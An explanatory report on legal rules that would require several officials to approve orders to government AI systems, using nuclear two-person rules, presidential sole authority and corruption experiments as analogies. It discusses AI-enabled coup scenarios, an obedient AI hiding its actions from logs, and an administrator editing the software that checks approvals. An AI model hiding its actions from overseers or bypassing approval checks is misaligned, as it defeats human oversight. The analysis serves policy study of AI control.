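# Requiring several officials to approve orders to a government AI system

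## What it means for several officials to approve an order to a government AI

An approval rule for a government AI system is a legal requirement that certain orders to the system take effect only if named officials, besides the president, consent to them. A government AI system is any AI system that federal officials operate or direct, whoever built it. Approval rules resemble the older two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which two qualified people must both be present and act before anyone can complete a critical task. They also resemble a scattered set of older federal statutes that forbid one official to act until another agrees.

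In early December 2026, the United States had no publicly known rule requiring several officials to approve an order to a government AI. Evidence about how such a rule would work has to come by analogy from nuclear command, existing statutes, and past confrontations between presidents and officials who refused them. Some of these analogies are loose.

The main doubt about requiring several approvals is whether officials whom the president can replace are a real check or only a delay. The president can dismiss most officials senior enough to hold this power, so a president who is refused can try again with a successor.

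### Two imagined orders

Suppose a president orders a federal AI system to compile investigative files on the organizers of a protest movement (the "protest order"). The system can already read purchased data, agency records and camera footage, and it can finish overnight what would take a team of investigators months. Waiting a week for approval would put nobody in danger and would do little harm to any legitimate purpose.

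Now suppose intruders are shutting down parts of the power grid. An AI system that defends the grid can stop them if it cuts off certain networks and disables the intruders' machines within ten minutes, and the president tells it to go ahead. Here the harm comes from delay. If the order also needs approval from an official who is on a plane and can't be reached in time, a region could lose its electricity.

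People use "approval" loosely for several arrangements, and the two orders help distinguish them. One is authentication, which is proof that an order comes from the person entitled to give it. It protects against impostors, which matters a good deal in the grid case, since someone who has broken into the network may also try to issue commands. It doesn't help with the protest order, which really does come from the president, because authentication doesn't show whether an order is lawful or wise.

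Consultation means that the president must seek advice but need not follow it. Suppose a statute requires the president to consult the attorney general before the system opens files on anyone. The attorney general may object that there is no evidence of a crime, and the president can still order the system to proceed. Even then, the requirement creates a pause, probably a memo, and a witness who can later testify that the president knew of the objection.

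Concurrence is consent without which an order has no legal effect. If a statute requires the attorney general's concurrence, the attorney general becomes an approving official whose refusal makes the order invalid. Staff who run the system anyway are acting without authority and may have to answer for it. But a system that accepts the president's credential alone will carry out the order even if it is invalid, so the concurrence rule also needs a technical control that blocks the system until the attorney general consents.

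The same rule looks dangerous for the grid order, because ten minutes is very little time to find an official, explain the attack and get an answer. One remedy is a standing authorization, a single approval that covers a class of later actions. For example, officials could agree in January that the system may isolate compromised equipment, and it would not need new approval to do so in July. The risk is that a loosely worded class, such as "responses to threats against public order", would also cover the protest order.

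### Dismissing an official and doing the official's job

If the attorney general refuses to approve the protest order, what the president can do next depends on which of two powers the president holds, and people often confuse the two.

At-will removal is the power to dismiss an official without giving a reason. A president who has only that power can dismiss the attorney general but still needs consent from a replacement. The replacement could be a new appointee or an acting official, who temporarily performs the duties of a vacant office without Senate confirmation to that office. That person must be willing to sign and to accept any legal risk of signing. The president may go through several people before finding one, and the public will probably notice.

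A power to do the official's job is much stronger than a power to dismiss the official. It would let the president give the attorney general's consent personally, without dismissing anyone. One person would then both issue and approve the order, and the rule would require consultation at best. In a middle case, the president directs the attorney general to sign or be dismissed. The signature is still the attorney general's own act, and the attorney general can still refuse.

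If officials can be replaced, an approval rule is strongest against urgent orders and weakest against orders that can wait. The president can't replace a cabinet officer in ten minutes, so in the grid case an official who refuses has something close to an absolute veto. A mistaken veto would also do the most harm in that case. In the protest case the president has weeks, so the same official's refusal is only as big an obstacle as finding a successor.

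### Why the number of people matters

Before AI, the protest order would have taken many people to carry out. Investigators would have had to pull records, analysts to read them, and lawyers to justify the work. Any of them could have refused, leaked, or delayed the request.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, treats the executive branch's reliance on human employees as one of the main restraints on it. Soldiers and civil servants hold varied values that differ somewhat from the president's. They have their own duty to obey the law and uphold the Constitution, and they lack many of the president's legal protections, so taking part in an abuse can harm them personally. An AI system built simply to obey would have no conscience, no later career to protect and no fear of prosecution. O'Keefe adds that a wicked employee can do only so much damage, whereas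 one AI system might eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies, with every copy acting in unison.

O'Keefe's own example resembles the protest order. He imagines a system that merges lawfully collected information from many agencies, including commercial data, security camera footage and mortgage applications, then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. It would probably find thousands of real offenses. A malicious government could use it against opponents and spare allies, and defendants rarely succeed in arguing that prosecutors singled them out. Every step might be legal. O'Keefe has argued elsewhere that government AI should be designed to follow the law, but cases like this lead him to think that such a design is not enough on its own, because the law has gaps and a capable system will be good at finding them.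 He proposes that Congress approve sensitive deployments in advance. The same reasoning supports asking a human official to judge particular orders, since a person can refuse an order that is lawful but abusive.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar case in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members voted within hours to end it. Various commanders refused orders during the crisis, and Forethought judges that their refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Part of the chain of command did obey, since troops reached the parliament building, and the legislators' vote mattered as well. Still, the episode suggests that refusal by some of the people in the chain,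 which obedient machines would not have offered, can be enough to slow a leader down.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) expects considerable pressure to make government AI follow the law, so it does not treat blind loyalty as the default outcome. The greater risks it identifies are a leader who pushes hard for loyalty and a crisis in which nobody has time to object. In one scenario, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch and insists that it put presidential directives first, with minimal legal checks. The president continues despite resignations and press criticism until the courts let the automation proceed. In a military scenario, developers train a system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority in a conflict. Both scenarios depend on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025.

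Some people think that replacing human staff with AI would make official conduct easier to trace. Human officials keep much of what they do in their heads and can coordinate in unrecorded conversations. AI systems often write out their reasoning, and they automatically leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious conduct. Forethought itself makes this point, and proposes that agencies log their use of AI comprehensively and that the logs count as federal records. On this view, the protest order would leave far better records in 2026 than it would have in 1970.

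That is a good argument for logging, but a weaker one for doing without people who might refuse. A log restrains very little if its only readers work for the president who gave the protest order. Forethought therefore wants automatic alerts to reach oversight bodies such as congressional committees or something like the courts that review intelligence surveillance. Even then, the alert comes after the system has started, and perhaps after it has finished, while a reluctant investigator delays the work before it is done. O'Keefe also doubts that the log would be reliable, since an obedient system could be very good at hiding what it did.

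An approval rule would put a few humans back where there used to be thousands. An approving official can stop the entire protest order, which no single clerk could do. But the old restraint came from many people whom no president had chosen and who were tedious to dismiss, while the new one would come from a handful whom the president mostly picks.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Companies supply much of the federal government's advanced AI under contract. The best-documented case is Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Forethought relays reports that the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and for help with targeting in the conflict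 with Iran. Suppliers see little of how the government uses their models, because such contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

Contract terms seemed a possible check until talks between Anthropic and the department failed. Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which barred contractors from using its products in defense work. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

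The appeals court's reasoning bears on whether a supplier could act as a second approver. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. The judges found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited times when the model had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. Refusal, which can be a safeguard in a human employee, therefore counted toward a finding of national-security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to decline, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

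Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government may come to depend less on suppliers in any case. The administration's budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which Congress had not granted when MeriTalk published *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

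The White House's own measures, by contrast, are directed at AI companies. In late September leading AI developers signed the White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Its commitments are voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Its reported charter covers infrastructure, cybersecurity, civil liberties and whether laboratories should have to report security breaches. Its members include Michael and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and its findings go to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence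 Force'*. These accounts don't mention any measure on who may give orders to the government's own AI systems.

Congress has come closer to the subject, mostly through the annual defense authorization act. According to Lawfare, the act for fiscal year 2026, already law, gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Defense Department's legal analysis, and directs intelligence agencies to track whether their AI systems are safe and lawful. It also creates a committee of senior defense leaders to follow progress toward very advanced AI, with a report due by the beginning of 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. These provisions cover monitoring and reporting, but none requires a second official to approve an order.

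The House passed its version of the 2027 bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The bill goes further in one respect. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted limits on military AI, which *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes as ensuring that "a human" has the final decision when autonomous weapons kill and that a human controls any nuclear launch. Such a rule stops a machine from deciding alone but still lets a president do so, since a president is a human. The protest order involves no weapon, so only the surveillance provisions could apply to it, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the committee's text on surveillance is less specific than rival Democratic proposals.

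Negotiators had not released the final defense bill by December 4, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that they expected to do so within days. The final text could differ from the committee's. Separately, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September that advanced AI systems should need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. As described, their bill covers whether a system may be deployed, but not who may command it afterward.

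Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised investigations that extend to AI companies, surveillance and government technology. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. An approval rule that the president opposed would therefore need many Republican votes to become law.

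## The nuclear two-person rule

The nuclear forces have more experience than any other part of government with preventing one person from acting without another. Their two-person rule covers the people who guard, repair and fire the weapons. It does not apply to the president, who alone can order the weapons' use, so it is a poor model for checking a president. It is more useful for learning what a second person needs to know and how a second person can fail.

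### What the rule requires

The Defense Department groups the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons under the word "surety" and sets four standards for it. The current wording appears in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The armed services must take measures to:

- keep a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion;
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
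- prevent inadvertent arming or launch;
- prevent unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorized launch of a weapon.

The mention of digital means was new, but a Department of Defense official said in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

The department uses "prevent" to mean only minimizing the chance of an event, with no absolute assurance. Its definition of deliberate unauthorized use includes any nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized, so a reckless launch on the president's order would still count as authorized.

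The U.S. Air Force calls its version of the rule the two-person concept. The concept includes "no-lone zones", which the Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described as areas where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. The aim in 2013 was to prevent a lone person from performing an unauthorized act. The instruction's replacement, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), changed the aim to minimizing and detecting opportunities for such an act.

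Each member of the team must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to detect promptly when the other does something wrong or unauthorized, and step in at once to stop it. A person who lacks these qualifications may enter a no-lone zone only when escorted by a qualified two-person team. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touched nothing. The Air Force makes some practical exceptions. For example, a team member may use a lavatory inside the zone if at least two others remain and the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

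The Air Force also limits who may pair with whom. A guard who controls entry to a no-lone zone can't form a team with someone inside it. Two people who hold only interim certification can't work as a pair. People with access to Sigma 14, the Energy Department's category for information on how someone might bypass a weapon's safeguards, can't join a team that could reach a weapon.

Both people must first pass a screening program that does not apply to the president. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), supervisors and medical staff keep evaluating members for as long as they hold the job, and every military member takes a drug test each calendar year. "Critical" positions require a Top Secret clearance and "controlled" positions a Secret one, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).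 Members must be U.S. citizens, and investigators recheck their backgrounds every five years, according to The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42*.

An approval rule for AI could copy the Air Force's requirement that each person be competent to detect an improper act. Under that test, an attorney general who approves the protest order after reading a two-line summary would need an escort, because the summary would not show which records the system will search or how it picks its subjects.

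### How a launch order passes through a Minuteman crew

The Minuteman III is the United States' land-based long-range nuclear missile. Five underground launch control centers, miles apart, share control of each squadron of fifty missiles. Two certified officers must be on duty in each center. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) allows one of them to sleep during quiet periods. Both must be awake when someone has unlocked the container of authenticators or opened the launch codes, when the blast door is unsecured, and when most kinds of visitor are present.

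A launch order arrives as a short coded message. The officers unlock their container and take out sealed authenticators, which carry codes that only a genuine order will match. Both officers must authenticate the order before they send any command to the missiles.

According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, the crew then enters the number of the war plan and the codes that unlock the missiles, and the two officers turn their keys together. The designers laid out the controls so that one person could not work them all.

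Even then the crew has cast only one vote. When a second center sends the same command, the missiles launch. If no second vote comes, the lone command takes effect only after a timer runs out, presumably so that a single crew that has survived an attack can still fire. The Air Force sets the timer to at least 30 minutes to give the other centers time to notice the command and cancel it. Normally at least two centers must be able to monitor each missile and block its launch, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must start blocking it immediately. The distant crews are a safeguard in case two officers in one room conspire or one threatens the other.

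The voting system is much less useful to a crew that wants to refuse a valid order. Any two of the five centers can launch all fifty missiles, so the launch could go ahead even if the other three crews refused, as Blair pointed out. The system works this way because the Air Force wants a valid order to get through even if an enemy has destroyed most of the centers.

### Submarines and coded locks

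A submarine at sea has no second crew to vote on a launch, so more people on board take part. In Blair's account, the captain, the executive officer and others authenticate the order together. The message also supplies the combination to a safe holding a key the crew needs to fire. For most of the Cold War, though, a submarine crew could physically launch without any code from shore, because the Navy feared that an attack would cut communications. The Pentagon's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review called for coded control devices on the submarines by 1997.

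Other weapons have had coded locks for longer. President Kennedy ordered the first permissive action links in 1962, for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes them as mechanical systems that keep anyone from arming or firing a weapon without first entering an authorized code. The Air Force applies the two-person idea to the codes as well, so no individual or courier team may hold a combination of Minuteman codes that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

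The protection a lock gives depends on who has its code. Blair wrote that the Air Force had left the unlock code for Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied that crews ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile. If Blair was right, the lock provided very little protection for years.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons are more like an approval rule than two keys in one room are, because someone far away has to supply a code before the people holding the weapon can use it. Engineers could build a similar lock into a government AI system by splitting a cryptographic key among the approving officials. In nuclear command, though, the code is sent with the president's order, so the lock restrains everyone except the president.

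### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, during the Watergate scandal, Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to serve on a Minuteman crew. He had served for about two decades and had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. After his instructors explained the safeguards against an unauthorized launch by a crew, Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

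The Air Force pulled Hering out of the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being. He lost his appeal and left the service in 1975.

The crew's checks did not cover his question. The authenticators show that an order is genuine, the second officer and the second center guard against a crew acting without one, and no step assesses the president's judgment.

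The Air Force had a reasonable argument for not having launch officers judge whether the president was fit. A lieutenant underground sees almost none of the intelligence behind an order. If each launch officer made that judgment, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched, and deterrence depends on the enemy believing that they would be. But this argument applies to junior officers with a few minutes and little information. It doesn't show that nobody should judge the president's fitness, though anyone who does will have to be more senior and better informed.

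Some people answer that the chain of command already contains such a person, because they expect a general to refuse an obviously insane order. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, doubts that we can rely much on this, because a bad order may not look insane. It could be a terrible, escalatory response to a real crisis, or bad judgment that bellicose advisers encouraged. The Congressional Research Service also expects that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and changes than to refusal. Officers have another reason to keep quiet, since Hering lost his career for asking a question, without disobeying an order.

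### Lapses

No American nuclear weapon has ever detonated without authorization, and the two-person rule deserves some of the credit. It is easier to study lapses in following the rule than to measure how much it has helped, because it works alongside coded locks, warhead design and guards, and because unauthorized attempts would be rare under any system.

The best-known lapse began on August 29, 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without realizing they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana the next day. For about 36 hours, nobody knew the warheads were missing. Several teams were supposed to check what the missiles carried, but each skipped the check or did it badly. The Air Force relieved four senior officers of their commands, disciplined others and decertified a bomb wing from its wartime mission, according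 to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In 2013 the Associated Press reported that missile launch officers had twice that year broken safety rules by leaving a blast door open while one of the two crew members slept. Early in 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. It investigated nearly a hundred officers and removed nine commanders. The Malmstrom case is more worrying for the two-person rule, which assumes that each officer will report the other's misconduct, because dozens of screened and certified colleagues cheated together or kept silent about it.

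The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to apply the rule to computers. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, copied a large number of the agency's classified files and gave many of them to journalists. Administrators need broad access to keep a network running, and the agency did not require anyone to watch them use it. That June General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators.

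An August 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had introduced two-person controls on entry to its data centers and machine rooms. But the agency had not consistently locked the server racks inside those rooms or fully deployed technology to monitor privileged users. It also could not document that it had reduced the number of those users, because its records of them were poor. The New York Times obtained the audit through a lawsuit and reported on it in 2017.

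The NSA's difficulty is more relevant to a government AI system than missile launch procedures are. A Minuteman crew performs a few fixed actions that a trained partner can easily recognize, but an administrator types thousands of commands, and a colleague who is watching may not see which one matters. A government AI system will also have administrators. If one of them can edit the software that checks for the attorney general's approval, a president could have the protest order carried out with only that administrator's help, even if the attorney general refuses.

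### Scrutiny or shared responsibility

The case for a second person rests on probability. If each of two officials would go along with a wrongful act one time in ten, and their decisions are independent, both will go along one time in a hundred. Anti-corruption bodies recommend the same safeguard for contracts and permits, calling it the "four-eyes principle". Several economists have tested it in the laboratory, and their results give reason to doubt this calculation.

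Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had participants play a bribery game for ten rounds with the same partners. A briber offered an official between 0 and 12 units of experimental money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who rejected it kept the original amount, and the rest of the tripled sum went to the public. An official who accepted it kept the tripled sum and then chose whether to deliver the favor. Delivery cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public was four other participants in some sessions and a donation to Doctors Without Borders in others, so the harm was real.

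Some groups had one official, and others had two who decided jointly. Joint officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they still disagreed after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal. In one pair of treatments, each joint official received as much as a lone official would have, so any difference had to come from deciding together.

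Schikora found that two officials completed corrupt deals more often than one did, although independent decisions would have produced fewer deals or at most the same number. Arguments about profit dominated the pairs' messages and crowded out concern for others, which may explain the difference. A lone official was often tempted to keep the bribe and do nothing in return, which ruined the briber's trust. Pairs were better at seeing that keeping their side of the bargain would bring more bribes in later rounds.

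The wider evidence is limited and mixed. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one, by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, in which it reduced corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side, which made no difference when the game was played once but lowered bribes when the same people played repeatedly.

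These games lack much of what makes the nuclear rule work. The players had not been screened, faced little or no risk of punishment and had no legal duty to stop each other, whereas an airman who ignores the two-person rule can face military discipline. Under the nuclear rule, each partner also checks what happens against a written procedure. An official judging the protest order would have no such definite standard, and two officials who both hoped to keep the president's favor could easily talk each other into a justification. In Schikora's game, an initial disagreement also gave the willing partner two more chances to persuade the other. Letting the first refusal stand, at least until the facts change, would remove those chances.

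Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, warned more generally in a 2004 article that adding guards can make a nuclear facility less secure. Each new guard might be an insider who helps a thief. Each guard may also do less, assuming the others are watching, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Minot mistake looks like shirking, since each team could assume that another had checked the missiles.

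Sagan's point about insiders applies to some approval rules more than others. If every official must consent, adding one can't make it easier to get an abusive order approved, unless it makes the others careless. The danger arises with threshold approval, which requires approval from any k of n named officials, such as two of five, so that an urgent order need not wait for someone who is out of reach. This would suit the grid order, where one official may be on a plane. But if each official independently had a 20 percent chance of approving the protest order, the president would succeed 20 percent of the time with one approving official, 4 percent if two named officials both had to agree, and about 26 percent if any two of five were enough. The two-of-five rule would then be weaker than requiring approval from a single named official.

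Real officials are not independent either. If the same president appointed all of them for their loyalty, they will tend to agree, and the second signature adds little to the first. The Air Force avoids some shared weaknesses by controlling who may form a pair, and the airmen do not owe their posts to the person whose conduct they are checking.

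## The president's sole authority over nuclear use and proposals for a second approval

Launch crews work in pairs, but the president can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent, a power that officials call sole authority. Since at least 1972, when Senator William Fulbright proposed a ban on nuclear first use without congressional approval, critics have argued that someone else should have to agree. Their proposals, and the replies to them, are the fullest debate available on whether a president's commands should require other people's approval.

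### How one person came to hold the power

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote the order to bomb Hiroshima, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it on July 25, 1945, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. President Truman did not sign the order, and Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". The only nuclear attacks in history also took place under a kind of concurrence rule, because the United States and Britain had promised in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 that neither would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent.

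Truman took control of the use of atomic bombs the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. As Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, Groves reported on August 10 that another bomb would be ready about a week later. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning. According to his commerce secretary's diary, Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

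The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the weapons from the Army to a civilian commission whose five members the president appointed. It also let the president order weapons delivered to the military for any purpose he judged necessary to defend the country. The Act did not require the president to approve each use after delivery, and early bombs had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted a policy paper, NSC-30, which left the decision to the president.

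Sole authority thus began as a restraint on the military. The argument that there is only time for one person to decide came later, with Soviet bombers and missiles. Truman's reason doesn't rule out a second approver, since requiring another civilian's consent would still keep generals from deciding. Deciding alone may make a president more dependent on the military. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that whoever supplies the president's information and decision criteria gains enormous influence over the choice.

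The government claims that the president's sole authority over nuclear use comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief. The Congressional Research Service calls the authority "inherent" in that role. Knight-Boyle describes it as largely a tradition of policy that officials defend with the commander-in-chief clause. A classified Defense Department instruction and a 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy both restate the authority. In 1962, President Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that logic gave no reason for the president to have the decision, and that "History had given him this power." Because so much of the arrangement is executive policy, a president could add a second approval by order, but the next president could remove it just as easily.

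### Minutes and people

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who has served on the National Security Council staff, distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. The system's designers had the first case in mind. The table's estimates for a missile attack from Russia come from Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021).

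| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| A long-range missile flies from Russia to the United States | About 30 minutes; perhaps half that from a submarine close to shore |
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once |
| Ground radars can pick up the missile | About 10 minutes after its launch |
| The president hears the warning, reviews the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes |
| The Pentagon's command center sends out the order | About 1 minute |
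| Minuteman missiles fire | About 2 minutes after the order |
| Submarines fire | About 15 minutes after the order |

Officers first bring senior officials into an emergency conference, and then the president. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the general who heads Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would normally join, but any of them might be out of reach in so short a time. If the president wants to consider a nuclear strike, the command center convenes a formal decision conference. The president can pick from a book of plans that lawyers have already reviewed, or ask for a new one if time allows.

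The president then reads a code from a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", to prove his identity. The defense secretary may help confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer at the Pentagon can do that instead. The center then sends the crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. At every step, the officials involved either advise the president or authenticate the order, and none has the legal power to withhold consent.

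Kos and Gibbons (2025), in *A Sobering Duty*, studied how each president since Truman has dealt with sole authority. They find that presidents consulted advisers but did not always follow their advice. They also argue that, though no law requires consultation, it is close to compulsory in practice because the emergency conference has to come before the order.

When the president initiates a nuclear order, there may be no incoming attack forcing a quick decision. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have stopped to find out why the president was asking. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that a president would need many people's cooperation, and that their questions would slow the process.

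These people are a real obstacle to a president who orders an attack in peacetime for no reason, but much less of one during a war. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that there isn't much protection against "the president being erratic in a war". The law of armed conflict requires civilian harm to be proportionate to the military objective, but Weaver explained that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if officials could show that it would save 170 million Americans. An officer who refuses a lawful order risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and the death penalty in wartime, and so has strong reasons to give the president the benefit of the doubt.

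At the same 2017 hearing, a senator asked what would happen if a president ignored legal advice that a launch order was unlawful. Kehler answered that it would be a "very interesting constitutional situation" (Singh 2018, *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*). Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but a president can dismiss an officer who refuses.

### Schlesinger and Milley

Senior officials have twice been worried enough about a president to insert themselves into the process for ordering a nuclear strike. In 1974, near the end of the Watergate scandal, President Nixon was drinking heavily and many advisers thought him unstable. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the joint chiefs that any emergency order from Nixon should go through Schlesinger himself or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger first. The evidence is thin. Knight-Boyle and the Union of Concerned Scientists'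 *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2019) both rely on Schlesinger's New York Times obituary, published 40 years later, and neither cites a written order.

General Mark Milley's actions are much better documented, because he defended them to Congress. After rioters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say the United States was not planning an attack. In a memorandum to Congress that September, Milley wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. Presidential and Defense Department directives already included the chairman in the decision conference so that the president would be fully informed.

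If the reports are accurate, Schlesinger wanted orders to wait for his approval or Kissinger's, which amounts to concurrence. Milley asked only to be told, which is closer to ensuring consultation. Neither instruction could have bound the officers who received it once they had an authenticated order from the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene and that nobody knows what would have happened if Nixon had given an order.

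In these episodes, the officials would have been relying on other officers to disobey the president because of a phone call or a conversation. Some people are reassured that responsible officials stepped in when it seemed necessary, but Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two Columbia University professors, argue that such a safeguard is unreliable and sets a bad constitutional precedent. A general who delays an unstable president's order could also delay a sound president's order because he dislikes the policy. A legal approval rule would at least settle in advance who may refuse and on what grounds.

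### Whose consent each proposal requires

Betts and Waxman proposed a rule of this sort in 2017. The defense secretary would certify that the order really comes from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it is lawful. Either could delegate the task. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, would require two officials in the presidential line of succession to agree, probably the vice president and the speaker of the House in most cases. Members of Congress have introduced bills that take several other approaches.

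| Proposal | Who must agree | Which orders |
|---|---|---|
| Betts and Waxman | The defense secretary, on authenticity, and the attorney general, on legality | All except those given under enemy attack |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Two officials in the line of succession | All, with an exception if officials are out of reach |
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act | Congress, through a declaration of war that expressly authorizes the strike | First use |
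| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act | The defense secretary, who certifies to Congress that the order is valid and legal | First use |
| H.R. 8902 | Nobody; the defense secretary notifies Congress beforehand | Any use without a declaration of war |

The proposals also differ in the grounds they allow for refusal. Under the Betts and Waxman rule, the defense secretary's certificate authenticates the order, and only the attorney general judges its content. Singh, a political scientist who supports the rule, accepts that both officials might certify an order they consider unwise. The Union of Concerned Scientists would let either official in its proposal refuse because the order is illegal, the president seems mentally unfit, or a launch would be a bad idea.

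H.R. 8902 would leave the decision entirely with the president. It resembles the consultation American allies have sought since 1950, when Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington after Truman said he was considering using nuclear weapons in Korea. Truman refused to promise consultation and offered only a "desire" to keep Attlee informed. A 1958 agreement with Britain made consultation depend on circumstances, and NATO guidelines in 1962 promised it "if time permits". Presidents have accepted duties to consult mainly when they could decide whether the duty applied. A statutory requirement to notify Congress would be somewhat stronger than these commitments and would let members object publicly, but they might have very little time.

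### Speed and deterrence

Almost everyone in the debate treats retaliation and first use differently. A president may not have time to find and persuade a second official when missiles are 20 minutes away, but a delay of an hour or a day usually does little harm when no attack is under way. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher considers changes to the rules for retaliation unlikely and restraints on a first strike more promising.

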